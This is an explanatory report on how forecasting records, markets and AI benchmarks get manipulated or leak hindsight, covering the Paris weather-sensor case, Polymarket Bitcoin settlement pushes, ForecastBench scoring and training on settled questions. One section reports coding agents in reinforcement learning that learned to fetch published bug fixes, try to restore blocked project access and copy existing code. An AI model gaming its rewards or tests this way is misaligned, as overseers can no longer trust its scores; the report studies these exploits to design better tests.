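One trader bet $119 on the April 15 market and profited $21,398. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and the trader later deleted the account. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* puts the winnings from both days at about $34,000. Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, gives almost €30,000 for April 6 alone, which is hard to reconcile with that total. Bets on the two markets totaled about $1.4 million.

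Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that the complaint rested on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. Physical findings are stronger grounds for suspicion than an odd temperature curve, but the agency has not said what they were. The claim in headlines that someone used a hair dryer comes from online speculation.

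In April, Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that a French weather association suspected a betting scam. Established news outlets do not appear to have reported an arrest or an official finding since, and a cryptocurrency site's claim that a man faces charges remains unconfirmed. Tampering is therefore a well-supported allegation, but nobody has publicly proved who did it or that the winning traders were involved.

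On April 19, Polymarket switched to a station at Paris–Le Bourget airport. Mealha reports that the company neither cancelled the affected contracts nor refunded the losing bets. The new station may be harder to reach, but the market still depends on one thermometer.

People other than bettors also relied on the airport data. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather company and was among those who reported the anomaly, was monitoring the station for insurance policies that pay out based on measured weather. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use its readings, so a false value could endanger aircraft.

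### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

A trader can also change a record without falsifying anything. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, launched on February 12, 2026, pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period at or above its starting price. It originally settled on a single reading from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Someone holding "up" contracts could buy enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above the starting price, and collect even if it then fell back.

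This is closer to changing the event than to changing the record, because the purchases are real and the price is recorded accurately. But the altered price, like the false advance on ISW's map, only has to last until settlement.

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for this behaviour in Polymarket's public trading records and in prices on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. In a typical five-minute period, $3.15 million of Bitcoin traded on Binance, compared with about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket. But a manipulator only has to move the Bitcoin price slightly at the end of the period.

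After the contract launched, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period was about 50% higher than in the months before Polymarket offered such contracts. The increase was nearly four times as large in the 6% of periods when the contract's two outcomes were still almost equally likely. In those periods, about a quarter of the price change in the last ten seconds reversed within the next ten, which suggests that some of the trading reflected no lasting news about Bitcoin.

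Dai and colleagues labelled the 10% of periods with the most lopsided late trading as manipulated. They checked how often a side that Polymarket had priced at 90% or more lost when this trading went against it. They repeated the analysis after August 14, 2026, when Polymarket began settling on the average price over 60 seconds.

| | Feb 12 – Apr 8, single price | May 20 – Aug 6, single price | Aug 14 – Oct 31, 60-second average |
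|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the late trading imbalance, compared with 2025 | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Strong favourites that lost, with heavy late trading against them | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |
| Strong favourites that lost in normal periods | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The 34% figure shows that late trading could overturn an outcome, but not why people traded. Heavy selling lowers a price whether the sellers are manipulating a contract or reacting to news, so these periods would have had more upsets either way. The change in trading after the new rule took effect is better evidence of motive. The extra trading in nearly even periods became statistically indistinguishable from zero, although traders with real news about Bitcoin had the same reasons to trade as before.

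The profit estimates are less certain. Dai and colleagues identified 821 trading accounts (wallets) that together made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods between February and April, mostly at the expense of ordinary traders. They selected wallets that had made at least $2,000 across five or more of these periods, a method that also selects lucky traders. The group roughly broke even in normal periods, which fits manipulation but would also be expected from luck.

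The same caution applies to a second group of 921 wallets, chosen in the same way, whose profits in manipulated periods fell from $7.4 million before the switch to $8,000 afterwards. Traders who had simply been lucky before the switch would also have done worse after it. The change in trading behaviour makes it unlikely that luck alone explains the fall, but the exact sums depend on which wallets are included in the group.

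Another innocent explanation is that firms selling the contracts were trading Bitcoin to cover their risk. Dai and colleagues reject this because contracts priced at 90% or more usually leave little risk to cover, and because a firm would normally build its position gradually instead of in the last ten seconds.

They propose two changes to the contract, a longer period before settlement and an average price in place of a single reading. In their model, buy and sell orders arrive one at a time, and the manipulator can add one at the end. If the number of earlier orders n is even, the extra order can change the winner only when buys and sells are exactly balanced. If each order has a probability π of coming from a trader who knows the asset's true value, the chance of this is

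C(n, n/2) × [(1 − π²) / 4]^(n/2),

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose which half of the orders are buys. With π = 0.4, the chance is 42% after two orders, 10% after ten and 3% after twenty. The data fit this prediction. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule as the five-minute one, but the late trading imbalance rose by only about 7%, and the price did not detectably reverse afterwards.

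Averaging the price makes this kind of manipulation harder. Suppose Bitcoin has been $6 below its starting level for the last minute, and a manipulator lifts it by $12 for the final ten seconds. "Up" wins by $6 if the market settles on the closing price, but the push raises a 60-second average by only $2, so the average is still $4 below the starting level and "down" wins. To change that result, the manipulator would have to push the price much higher or hold it up for much longer. Dai and colleagues found little sign that traders had adapted by spreading their pushes across the full minute.

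### When tampering pays

Tampering is worth the risk, in purely financial terms, if

p × G > C + q × F.

Here G is the gain if the false value counts, p is the chance that tampering makes the difference, C is the cost, q is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty.

Suppose someone makes a bet like the $119 one in Paris and plans to heat the thermometer, with an even chance of success. The expected gain is 0.5 × $21,398, or about $10,700. Equipment and the possible loss of the stake might cost $100. If the chance of being caught is 10%, tampering pays unless the penalty is worse than losing about $106,000.

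The design of the record and the settlement rule affects every term.

| Term | Makes tampering more attractive | Makes it less attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Large bets at long odds; a single threshold that decides the outcome | Limits on bets; a score averaged over many questions |
| Chance of success | One source read at a known moment; a rule that ignores corrections | Several independent sources; an average over time; a wait for corrections |
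| Cost | A sensor near a public road; a page that one employee can change alone | Locked equipment; approval of each edit by a second person |
| Expected penalty | Anonymous accounts; no record of who made an edit | Verified identities; edit logs; a law that clearly applies |

The Bitcoin data suggest that manipulators tend to act when moving the price costs less. A given purchase moves the price most when few other people are trading, and 56% of the periods labelled as manipulated were overnight, compared with 40% of normal ones.

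The law deters manipulation unevenly. US exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but NPR notes that the Paris bet was placed on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which US regulators do not oversee. Heating a government weather instrument could be a crime wherever the bet is placed. Buying Bitcoin is ordinarily legal, so a prosecutor would have to prove why someone bought it.

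A contest can also remove most of the gain by changing how it scores. A small error in a temperature record can turn a losing bet into a winning one if the bet depends on whether the day reached 19°C. If the contest instead scores the average error over 100 days, falsifying one reading by 3 degrees changes an entrant's score by at most 0.03 degrees.

### Benchmarks that rely on markets and public pages

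Some AI benchmarks take their questions and answers from prediction markets, as ForecastGym does with Polymarket and Kalshi. People who tamper with the record for money can then corrupt a benchmark without knowing it exists. If a model gave Russia a 1% chance of taking Myrnohrad, its Brier score on that question would be 0.0001 with the correct answer and 0.98 with the false one. On a benchmark of 144 questions, the false answer would worsen the model's average by about 0.007, roughly three-quarters of the gap between the two best models in ForecastGym's main comparison.

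If every model had answered 1%, the ranking would stay the same. But a model that answered 50% would score 0.25 with either outcome, so the false outcome would help it overtake models that had forecast correctly.

A benchmark built on five-minute Bitcoin contracts would have regularly contained such errors before the rule change. If late pushes caused all the extra upsets that Dai and colleagues measured between February and April, they reversed the outcomes of about 280 of the 16,073 periods, just under 2%. A model could have improved its score by becoming less confident at night and at weekends, when pushes were more common. The improvement would reflect a real ability to predict the contract, but it would be weak evidence of how well the model understands Bitcoin.

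Publicly editable pages pose a more direct risk because a benchmark entrant could easily change the answer. Suppose a benchmark takes its answers from an online encyclopedia where volunteers usually remove false edits within an hour. If the organiser reads the page at a published time, an entrant can edit it a few minutes earlier and will probably succeed. If the organiser reads it at a secret random moment within a 30-day period, a false edit that lasts an hour has only a 1 in 720 chance of being on the page at that moment. Dai and colleagues suggest a similar random closing time for markets.

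None of these cases is known to involve an AI system acting on its own. Someone with access to ISW's map made the Myrnohrad edit, and a person is suspected of interfering with the instrument in Paris. Much of the Bitcoin trading was probably automated, since the opportunities came every five minutes around the clock, but the public records identify only wallets, not who or what made the decisions. A program that carries out its owner's plan to push the price is a tool for deliberate manipulation. To show that an AI system had chosen to tamper by itself, investigators would need its instructions and logs as well as its trades.

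## Scores and rewards given before the outcome is final

A system can benefit from errors in a record without changing the record. If the system is scored or rewarded before the errors are corrected, it has an incentive to do whatever makes the first figure look good.

Developers reward systems before outcomes are final because waiting would slow training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. The adjusted model then makes new attempts. If training took 100 of these rounds and each had to wait 30 days for outcomes, it would last more than eight years. Leaderboard organisers have a similar problem, because they want to rank new models while people still use them.

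### Paying on the first release

Suppose an online shop trains an AI agent to increase sales. The shop counts orders each week and subtracts returns a month later. The agent can write a clearer product description, which leads to one extra sale, or send misleading offers, which bring in three extra orders that customers later return.

| | First release | Revision | Mature value |
|---|---|---|---|
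| Action A | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Action B | +3 | −3 | 0 |

If the shop rewards the agent on the first release, B earns three times as much as A, so the agent learns B. The shop could instead charge the revision back to the agent when it arrives. If F is the first release, M is the mature value and d is the weight of the charge, the total reward is

F + d(M − F).

A still earns 1, while B earns 3(1 − d), so A is the better choice only if d exceeds two thirds. With d = 0.5, B earns 1.5 and still wins. In general, if a lasting action adds a and a temporary one adds a larger amount b, the lasting action earns more only if d exceeds 1 − a/b. If B temporarily added 10 orders, d would have to exceed 0.9.

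The charge also has to reach the agent. If the shop sets d at 0.9 but can trace only 70% of returns to the agent's offers, the average charge is 63% of the revision. B then earns 1.11 and A earns 1, so the agent still learns B. Many training methods also give later rewards less weight, which weakens the charge further.

This example relies only on arithmetic and the assumption that training finds the action with the highest reward. Companies use a similar idea when they reclaim executives' bonuses after restating their accounts. This is weak evidence about AI, because an executive can read the contract in advance, while a model in training adapts only to the rewards it receives. None of the AI training studies below penalized models for revisions. The direct evidence that training can teach models to exploit later information comes from coding agents.

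### Scoring open questions against the crowd

An organiser can also score forecasts against other people's forecasts until the outcome is known. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters. It takes half of its questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and generates the rest from datasets. Under the original rules in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the provisional score for an open platform question was the squared difference between the entrant's forecast and the crowd's forecast from the previous day. Once the question settled, the ordinary Brier score replaced the provisional one.

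Suppose the crowd puts an event at 70%, but the evidence justifies 90%.

| | Provisional score while the crowd is at 70% | Expected final Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who answers 90% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Forecaster who copies the crowd | 0 | 0.13 |

The copier ranks higher until the question settles or the crowd's forecast changes. If the crowd later moves to 90%, the provisional scores become 0 and 0.04, which is the right order. Karger and colleagues defended the rule by arguing that crowd forecasts approach the truth as the settlement date nears. The rule therefore favours copying most in the early weeks, when few final scores exist to correct the ranking.

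The rules required an answer to every question, but an entrant could benefit from the crowd's forecast by leaving a question blank, because the organisers filled in the crowd's answer. They filled in blanks this way so that entrants would gain nothing by collecting prices from the platforms' websites.

ForecastBench appears to have dropped the provisional scores. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the market-question score of the superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) using only their 57 settled questions. The result was 75.58, and the leaderboard showed 75.6, which strongly suggests that open questions no longer count. Dominus also reports that blank answers now count as 50% and that entrants must answer at least 95% of the questions.

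The organisers now subtract the market's Brier score from the entrant's, using the market price on the day forecasts are due. An entrant that copied that price would get an adjusted score of zero. In August 2026, 442 of the 527 entrants that Dominus tested had significantly larger errors than the market, and none had significantly smaller ones after a correction for the number of tests.

Copying the price therefore remains a good strategy. The leaderboard converts results to a scale on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. On that scale, a system that copied the ten-day-old price supplied in its prompt would have scored 70.9, at least as high as 204 of the 273 entries. The organisers' own baseline models had a median score of 51.5 when run without the price and 68.1 when run with it.

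Some models copy the market prices in their prompts. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point of it. It led the AI models on market questions even though newer models had joined the benchmark.

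This does not show that GPT-4.5 learned to copy market prices because of the provisional rule. A market price is good evidence, and the superforecasters saw it too. But a high score obtained by copying it is a poor measure of how well the model would forecast a question that has no market.

Developers can also use market prices as training rewards. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes prices as more frequent than final outcomes but subject to thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes. If a market regularly prices unlikely events at 5% when they happen 2% of the time, a model rewarded for matching the price will learn to answer 5%. An operator with enough money could also tamper with the price by pushing it towards the model's forecast.

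### Ranking systems on the questions that settle first

Leaving out open questions creates a different bias. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a different event will happen by the end of the year, and each event has a 30% chance. After four months, ten of the events have happened. Those ten questions have settled as "yes", but none of the other 90 can settle as "no" until the year ends.

| | Brier score after four months (10 questions) | Final Brier score (100 questions, 30 "yes") |
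|---|---|---|
| Always answers 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Always answers 60% | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The forecaster who exaggerates every probability looks much better until the deadline. Subtracting the market's score does not correct this. If the market also said 30%, the exaggerator appears to lead it by 0.33 after four months but trails it by 0.09 at the end. The crowd rule had the advantage of keeping the other 90 questions in the average. An organiser can avoid the bias by counting only questions whose deadline has passed, as with logical leakage in backtests.

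ForecastBench's dataset questions settle on fixed dates, so they do not favour "yes" in this way, but the earliest results come only from short-range forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a new system appears on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 dataset questions have settled, typically after about ten days, and joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. In the original design, the shortest forecast range was seven days and the next shortest was 30, so a system could lead the preliminary leaderboard without being able to forecast well beyond a week.

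Early rankings on ForecastBench have changed quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in mid-April, after more questions had settled. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison. By July, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute said its analysis suggested that early results were robust, but cautioned that they could still shift.

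An operator can exploit this instability by entering many versions of a system and advertising whichever one leads. If ten equally good versions each have an independent 10% chance of reaching first place by luck, at least one will do so 65% of the time. The real advantage is smaller because the versions' results tend to agree, as they do when an operator chooses between releases.

Karger and colleagues designed the benchmark to rescore forecasts against the latest version of the data, so dataset scores can change even after the question's date has passed. Rescoring eventually removes early errors from the ranking, but leaderboard scores quoted a month apart may be based on different outcomes for the same question.

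Published scores can change even when the forecasts and outcomes don't. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although Dominus found that their lead over the market had stayed the same. The public scale depends on the average difficulty of all settled market questions, and that average had risen by 37%. A company could make its system look better by comparing its own April score with a rival's August score, and a journalist could make the same comparison by accident.

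### Checking whether forecasts agree with one another

A developer can detect some forecasting errors before the outcome is known. If a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning, at least one answer is wrong. The developer can check for such inconsistencies and use the results to calculate a score or reward immediately.

Suppose three candidates are running and exactly one will win. Forecaster X gives them 80%, 15% and 5%, which add up to 100%. Forecaster Y gives them 20%, 20% and 70%, which add up to 110%. The third candidate wins.

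| | Excess over 100% | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster X | 0 | 0.522 |
| Forecaster Y | 10 points | 0.057 |
| Forecaster Y, after subtracting 3.3 points from each answer | 0 | 0.056 |

The consistency check ranks X above Y, although X was badly wrong. The check does detect a real fault, because correcting Y's inconsistency would have improved Y's score whoever won, but only by 0.001. The two forecasters' scores differ by 0.465.

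A model rewarded only for consistency could get a perfect score by giving every event and its opposite 50%, or by assuming one version of the future and answering every question to fit it. The second strategy can also win a contest. Paleka and colleagues consider a system asked in September 2024 to forecast political events in 2025. A careful forecaster would average over both possible winners of the US presidential election, while a gambler would assume that one candidate would win and make every forecast accordingly.

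In an extreme case, the election determines every answer and each candidate has a 50% chance of winning. The careful forecaster always gets 0.25. The gambler gets either 0 or 1, for a worse average of 0.5, but beats any number of careful forecasters half of the time. If organisers test many systems on one period, the top system may rank first because of a lucky assumption. Paleka and colleagues think it is unclear whether current models use this strategy, because the models' forecasts are often inconsistent. The claim that consistency rewards would encourage the strategy is inferred from the arithmetic, and none of the training studies here tests it.

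### Grading the reasoning

A second model can grade how a forecaster reached its answer. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, chose this approach because outcomes arrive slowly and scoring by outcome can reward lucky guesses. They checked by hand 150 attempts by leading AI agents on 30 live Polymarket questions. The agents predicted the right outcome about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it did not.

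In one system, an agent researches a question in stages and summarises what it knows after each one. A grading model, GLM-5.2, assesses each stage without knowing the outcome. It gives three marks, each from 0 to 2, in each of five areas: the choice of searches, the handling of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the accuracy of the agent's notes. The reward is the total divided by the maximum of 30, so a total of 24 gives a reward of 0.8. If the agent commits a serious fault, such as inventing a fact or using a leaked outcome, the reward is −1 regardless of the marks.

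The researchers trained two versions of a 35-billion-parameter model on these rewards, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table compares them with the same model before this stage of training and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| | ForecastBench, 229 questions (Brier score) | Polymarket, 126 questions (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the rubric | 0.192 | 0.162 |
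| After training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| After training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Human forecasts | – | 0.134 |

These are live questions, so the model seems to have learned something from the rubric that helps with real forecasts. The size of the benefit is less clear, because the GRPO version barely improved on the Polymarket questions despite receiving the same kind of reward. The PPO version also picked the correct outcome on those questions slightly less often than the model had before, 77.0% of the time compared with 77.8%.

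A rubric rewards the model for writing whatever the grader likes. The model might cite more sources, discuss alternatives it never seriously considered, or explain an arbitrary probability in confident detail. The hand-checked attempts add to this concern. If visible reasoning errors did not make the agents less accurate, removing them might improve the text more than the forecast. But thirty questions are too few to establish that, and a poor argument can easily lead to the right answer when only two outcomes are possible.

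Chai and colleagues also prove that grading each stage can reduce random noise in training without changing what the model learns on average. The proof assumes that the grades correctly reflect the expected final reward, which would not be true if the model had learned to get high grades without earning a higher final reward.

### Training on questions that have already settled

Developers can avoid these substitutes by using old questions whose outcomes are known. The usual reward is the negative of the Brier score, −(p − y)² for a forecast p and an outcome y. If the true chance is q, the expected reward is

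−(p − q)² − q(1 − q),

which is highest when the model answers q. Over many questions, honest probabilities therefore earn the most.

A single outcome is still a noisy measure of how good a forecast was. GRPO has the model attempt each question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and four attempts answer 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. If the event happens, their rewards are −0.25, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.04, with an average of −0.135. Training then makes the reasoning behind 70% and 80% more likely, although 60% was the best answer. Training on similar questions with the opposite outcome has to correct this. Xu et al. warn that such rewards may also teach a model to answer with an event's general frequency, or to produce reasoning that merely justifies the known outcome.

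*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an early example of training on old questions. Its models were trained on 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones, each with news articles published before the forecast date. An ensemble of seven training runs scored 0.190 on recent questions, significantly better than much larger models. In simulated betting on Polymarket, the ensemble made $52, a return of 10%.

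In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained their model to search for evidence. It searched the web while it worked on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions, with several filters to remove pages from after each forecast date. After one pass through the questions, its calibration had improved by 30–40%, meaning that its probabilities matched the frequency of events more closely. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, compared with 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in the same set-up. The difference is too small to show that the trained model forecasts better, but it cost about 5% as much to run.

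Any leaks that get past the filters matter more in training than in a test. A model that finds a page revealing the answer gets a high reward, so training can reinforce the search that led to it. Afifi and colleagues found that searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt and interpret this as better discipline. A model that had learned to stop when it found a leaked answer might also search less, so the drop is consistent with both explanations.

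Outcomes can also leak from one training question to another. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on a question about who will win an election and later gets one about who will win the primaries. The model has already learned who won the election from the reward on the first question, and that winner must also have won a primary. Training on each question only once does not prevent this, because the leak comes from a different question.

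Sorting the questions by date changes the task, even though it seems to solve the problem. By the time the model reaches a question about December, it has learned the outcomes from November, so it gets training in forecasting a few weeks ahead but little in forecasting a year ahead.

A developer could keep the full horizon by training in separate batches. The model would forecast every question in a batch before learning any of the outcomes, and the next batch would start only after the last of those questions had settled. Two years of data would provide eight batches of three-month questions, or two batches of year-long ones. With so few updates, reinforcement learning would achieve much less than it could, so developers have a strong incentive to accept some overlap between batches.

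Despite the overlap, the published score can still be valid if every test question concerns events after the last training outcome, although the model may have learned less about forecasting than its training rewards indicated. The score becomes unreliable when training and test questions cover the same months. Xu et al. recommend testing on questions that were still open during training. They also describe FutureWorld, a system that rewards a model on live questions after they settle, which avoids hindsight but requires waiting for outcomes again.

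### Coding agents that learned to look for fixes

The clearest evidence that models learn to exploit later information comes from software tasks in which that information is a bug's published fix. Cursor audited finished models and found that they retrieved such fixes during tests. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the behaviour emerging during training.

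The team trained agents on real bugs from public software projects and rewarded them for completing the repair. It first removed the links and labels that gave agents easy access to the project's later history. In the later stages of reinforcement learning, as the agents became more capable, they increasingly found new ways to look for the fixes, including trying to restore access to the project's online copy.

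The agents needed the internet to install software and read documentation, so the team kept it available but blocked commands that tried to retrieve a project from its public address, and told the agent why. When staff then read the agents' attempts, they found that the behaviour had effectively stopped. With the block in place, the average number of steps per task grew from 50 to 130 during training, which the team regards as a sign that the agents had learned to work on longer problems.

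The searches became more common during training, which is better evidence of learned behaviour than an audit of a finished model would be. However, the report doesn't count the attempts or fully separate the effect of the reward from that of growing ability. A more capable agent might search more places even if finding the fix had never been rewarded. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a second model for just as long on tasks with no fix to find, then test both models on tasks where a fix can be found.

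*Maco-RL* (November 2026), a training report, describes similar behaviour in another system. During early experiments, models retrieved fixes from project histories or copied existing versions of code they were supposed to write. This happened in training and on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench, so it could have raised published scores as well as rewards. The developers removed the histories and spare copies, and prevented agents from changing the test files.

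A penalty for later revisions would not have stopped these agents, because the fixes they copied were correct and no later correction would have removed the reward. The developers had to find out how the agents had obtained the answers, and did so by reading the records of individual attempts.

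## How tests can be designed against these exploits

Developers can read agents' logs to catch an exploit after it has happened. Testers can prevent many exploits by choosing when they collect forecasts, what data the system receives and how they determine the score. They usually need several of these measures at once, because each one leaves some exploits possible.

### Sealed forecasts of future events

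The most complete protection against hindsight leakage is a prospective test, in which forecasts are made before the outcomes are known. Disease forecast hubs run one every week. Bracher and Funk recommend that anyone comparing a new method with a hub's forecasts do so prospectively, as Google did in the season after its disputed backtest. FutureX tests AI agents prospectively on general questions. According to Chai and colleagues, it collects questions about upcoming events from 195 websites and scores the agents' answers after the events happen.

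The organiser also needs proof that nobody changed a forecast later. A forecaster can seal a forecast by publishing its hash before the outcome and the forecast itself afterwards. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check that it matches. The forecaster should add a long random number before hashing, because otherwise a rival could hash every whole percentage from 0% to 100% and see which one matches. The organiser has to limit each entrant to one sealed forecast per question, because someone who seals both 5% and 95% can later reveal the better one.

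Long entry periods reward forecasters who wait for more evidence. Suppose the evidence puts an event at 50% when a question opens and at 90% when it closes a month later. An honest forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.25 by answering on the first day and 0.09 by answering on the last. Metaculus, which runs contests between bots and people, has kept questions open only briefly in its bot contests, so all entrants have nearly the same news. Many people can't answer within minutes as bots can, so a comparison with humans needs forecasters who are available on short notice.

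Sealing forecasts does not protect against early access to the data. An employee of the statistics agency who has seen the figure can still submit a properly sealed and time-stamped forecast. Sealing also does not prevent tampering with the record.

The main drawback of live tests is the time they take, because a short one may not settle which system is better. In Chai and colleagues' September 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.184 to DeepSeek's 0.199 (lower is better). But it lost on 126 Polymarket questions, scoring 0.205 to DeepSeek's 0.153, and on FutureX, where it answered 73% correctly to DeepSeek's 80%.

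A single live period can also make a system look better than it is. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* reports that the company's AI agents forecast the finances of every S&P 500 company in August 2025, and that a simulated portfolio based on those forecasts had gained 26.6% by May 2026, compared with 16.9% for the index. The agents could not have known the later share prices, but ten months of returns are weak evidence of lasting skill. FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells forecasts.

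### Rebuilding what forecasters knew

Testers who can't wait can backtest on archived vintages. ALFRED holds vintages of economic data, and the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University maintains an open repository of epidemic indicators with historical snapshots. Bracher and Funk point to EpiBenchmark, a tool that retrieves the data as they stood on a past date and saves a fixed copy for scoring. It was at version 0.0.1 when they cited it.

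An archive only helps if the tester uses it consistently, and Ahmed's VINTAGE-TS protocol of September 2026 sets out rules for this. It stores each value with the dates between which it was current, so a program can look up the value that was current on any forecast date. It then limits both the inputs and the *labels*, the outcomes a model learns from.

A first release can serve as a label from the day the agency publishes it, but a mature value is available only after a wait, as in the earlier payroll example. Ahmed's current program trains only on months that have both labels. With the default wait of 180 days, on July 31, 2025 it would therefore discard six months of usable first releases for payrolls, from January to June.

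Each training example also keeps the inputs that were available on its date. A model trained in 2025 on an example from March 2020 gets the input figures as they stood in March 2020, even though the outcome it learns from came later. If the archive doesn't cover the date on which an outcome matures, the tester leaves that outcome blank instead of filling in today's figure.

The protocol includes a deliberately contaminated run, in which the tester replaces the original inputs with later revisions and changes nothing else. Ahmed tried this on synthetic data with a simple model that forecasts a series from its own recent values. The table shows the average error over 48 forecasts.

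| Target | Original inputs | Later revisions as inputs |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Value after 180 days | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Using later revisions appeared to improve forecasts of the 180-day value, although that difference could be chance. It made forecasts of the first release worse. In this simulation, reporting errors carried over from one month to the next, so the uncorrected inputs helped predict the error in the next first release, and the revisions removed that information. An unimpressive score therefore doesn't rule out leakage.

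Ahmed's software also checks for leaks more directly, by changing all the revisions published after the forecast date and confirming that the forecasts stay exactly the same. If any forecast changes, later data are leaking into the forecasts. Testers could apply this check to almost any backtest, and it would have exposed the use of corrected hospital data in Google's COVID-19 study.

The earliest value in an archive may not be the first one published. If an archive began collecting a series in 2005, its earliest value for January 1995 is the figure in force in 2005, after ten years of corrections. Treating that value as the first release makes the agency's early figures look more accurate than they were. Ahmed's software labels such values "first archived" and requires someone to check each series before labeling them first releases. An archive's dates can also differ slightly from the publisher's,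 so Ahmed suggests repeating the test with all data delayed by one business day.

Ahmed has so far tested the protocol only on simulated data, and the results don't show that a model benefits from knowing the revision history. Across five datasets, adding that history to a simple model raised its average error on the 180-day value from 1.01 to 1.23.

Archived vintages prevent hindsight leakage through a model's input data, but they don't remove revised figures the model learned in training. Many kinds of data also have no archive.

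### Models that cannot know later events

Developers can keep later events out of a model's memory by training it only on text from before the forecast date. Telling an ordinary model to ignore what it learned later is much easier, but models didn't reliably comply in the tests described earlier. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 Metaculus questions and concluded that this approach fails.

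*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced the date-limited model series ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models with yearly limits from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) built a larger series, here called PIT, with up to 4 billion parameters.

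Kelly and colleagues compared the 2024 versions of PIT and ChronoGPT with ordinary open models on seven tests of common sense and general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the tests and the average over all seven.

| Model | Parameters | Completing everyday descriptions | Easy science questions | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | 43.9 | 52.5 | 48.9 |
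| PIT | 1.5 billion | 64.3 | 49.5 | 53.8 |
| PIT | 4 billion | 72.2 | 54.4 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 1 billion | 62.0 | 72.2 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 4 billion | 76.0 | 81.8 | 69.2 |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 7 billion | 76.0 | 72.1 | 66.1 |

The larger PIT model is close to its rivals at completing descriptions, but on average it scores 11 points below the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and about the same as a Gemma a quarter of its size. Kelly and colleagues therefore understate the loss when they conclude that eliminating hindsight reduces performance "very little".

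They are probably right that the date limit is not the main cause. The 2024 PIT model had access to more recent text than LLaMA, which Meta released in early 2023, yet it scored lower. In Yan and colleagues' series, the 2013 model averaged 39.4% on a different set of tests and the 2024 model 41.8%, so losing eleven years of text lowered the average by only 2.4 points. The models are weaker mostly because of small budgets. Yan and colleagues needed about 2,000 hours of processor time for each model, and a tester who wants a much stronger model for every year has to pay for a much larger training run each time. All these models are far weaker than the leading ones of 2026.

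A date limit can also fail. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model that was trained on text dated before 1931 but has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after World War II. Later text can get in through modern introductions to old books and through documents with the wrong date. Yan and colleagues reduce this risk by sorting web pages by the date a crawler saved them, since a page saved in 2015 can't report what happened in 2016.

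Teaching such a model to follow instructions can reintroduce later knowledge, because developers often use modern models to write the training examples. Yan and colleagues limited each example to words from a source document of the right period, plus common connecting words. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to rate and converse with talkie during training, and acknowledge that this made talkie's behaviour less true to its period.

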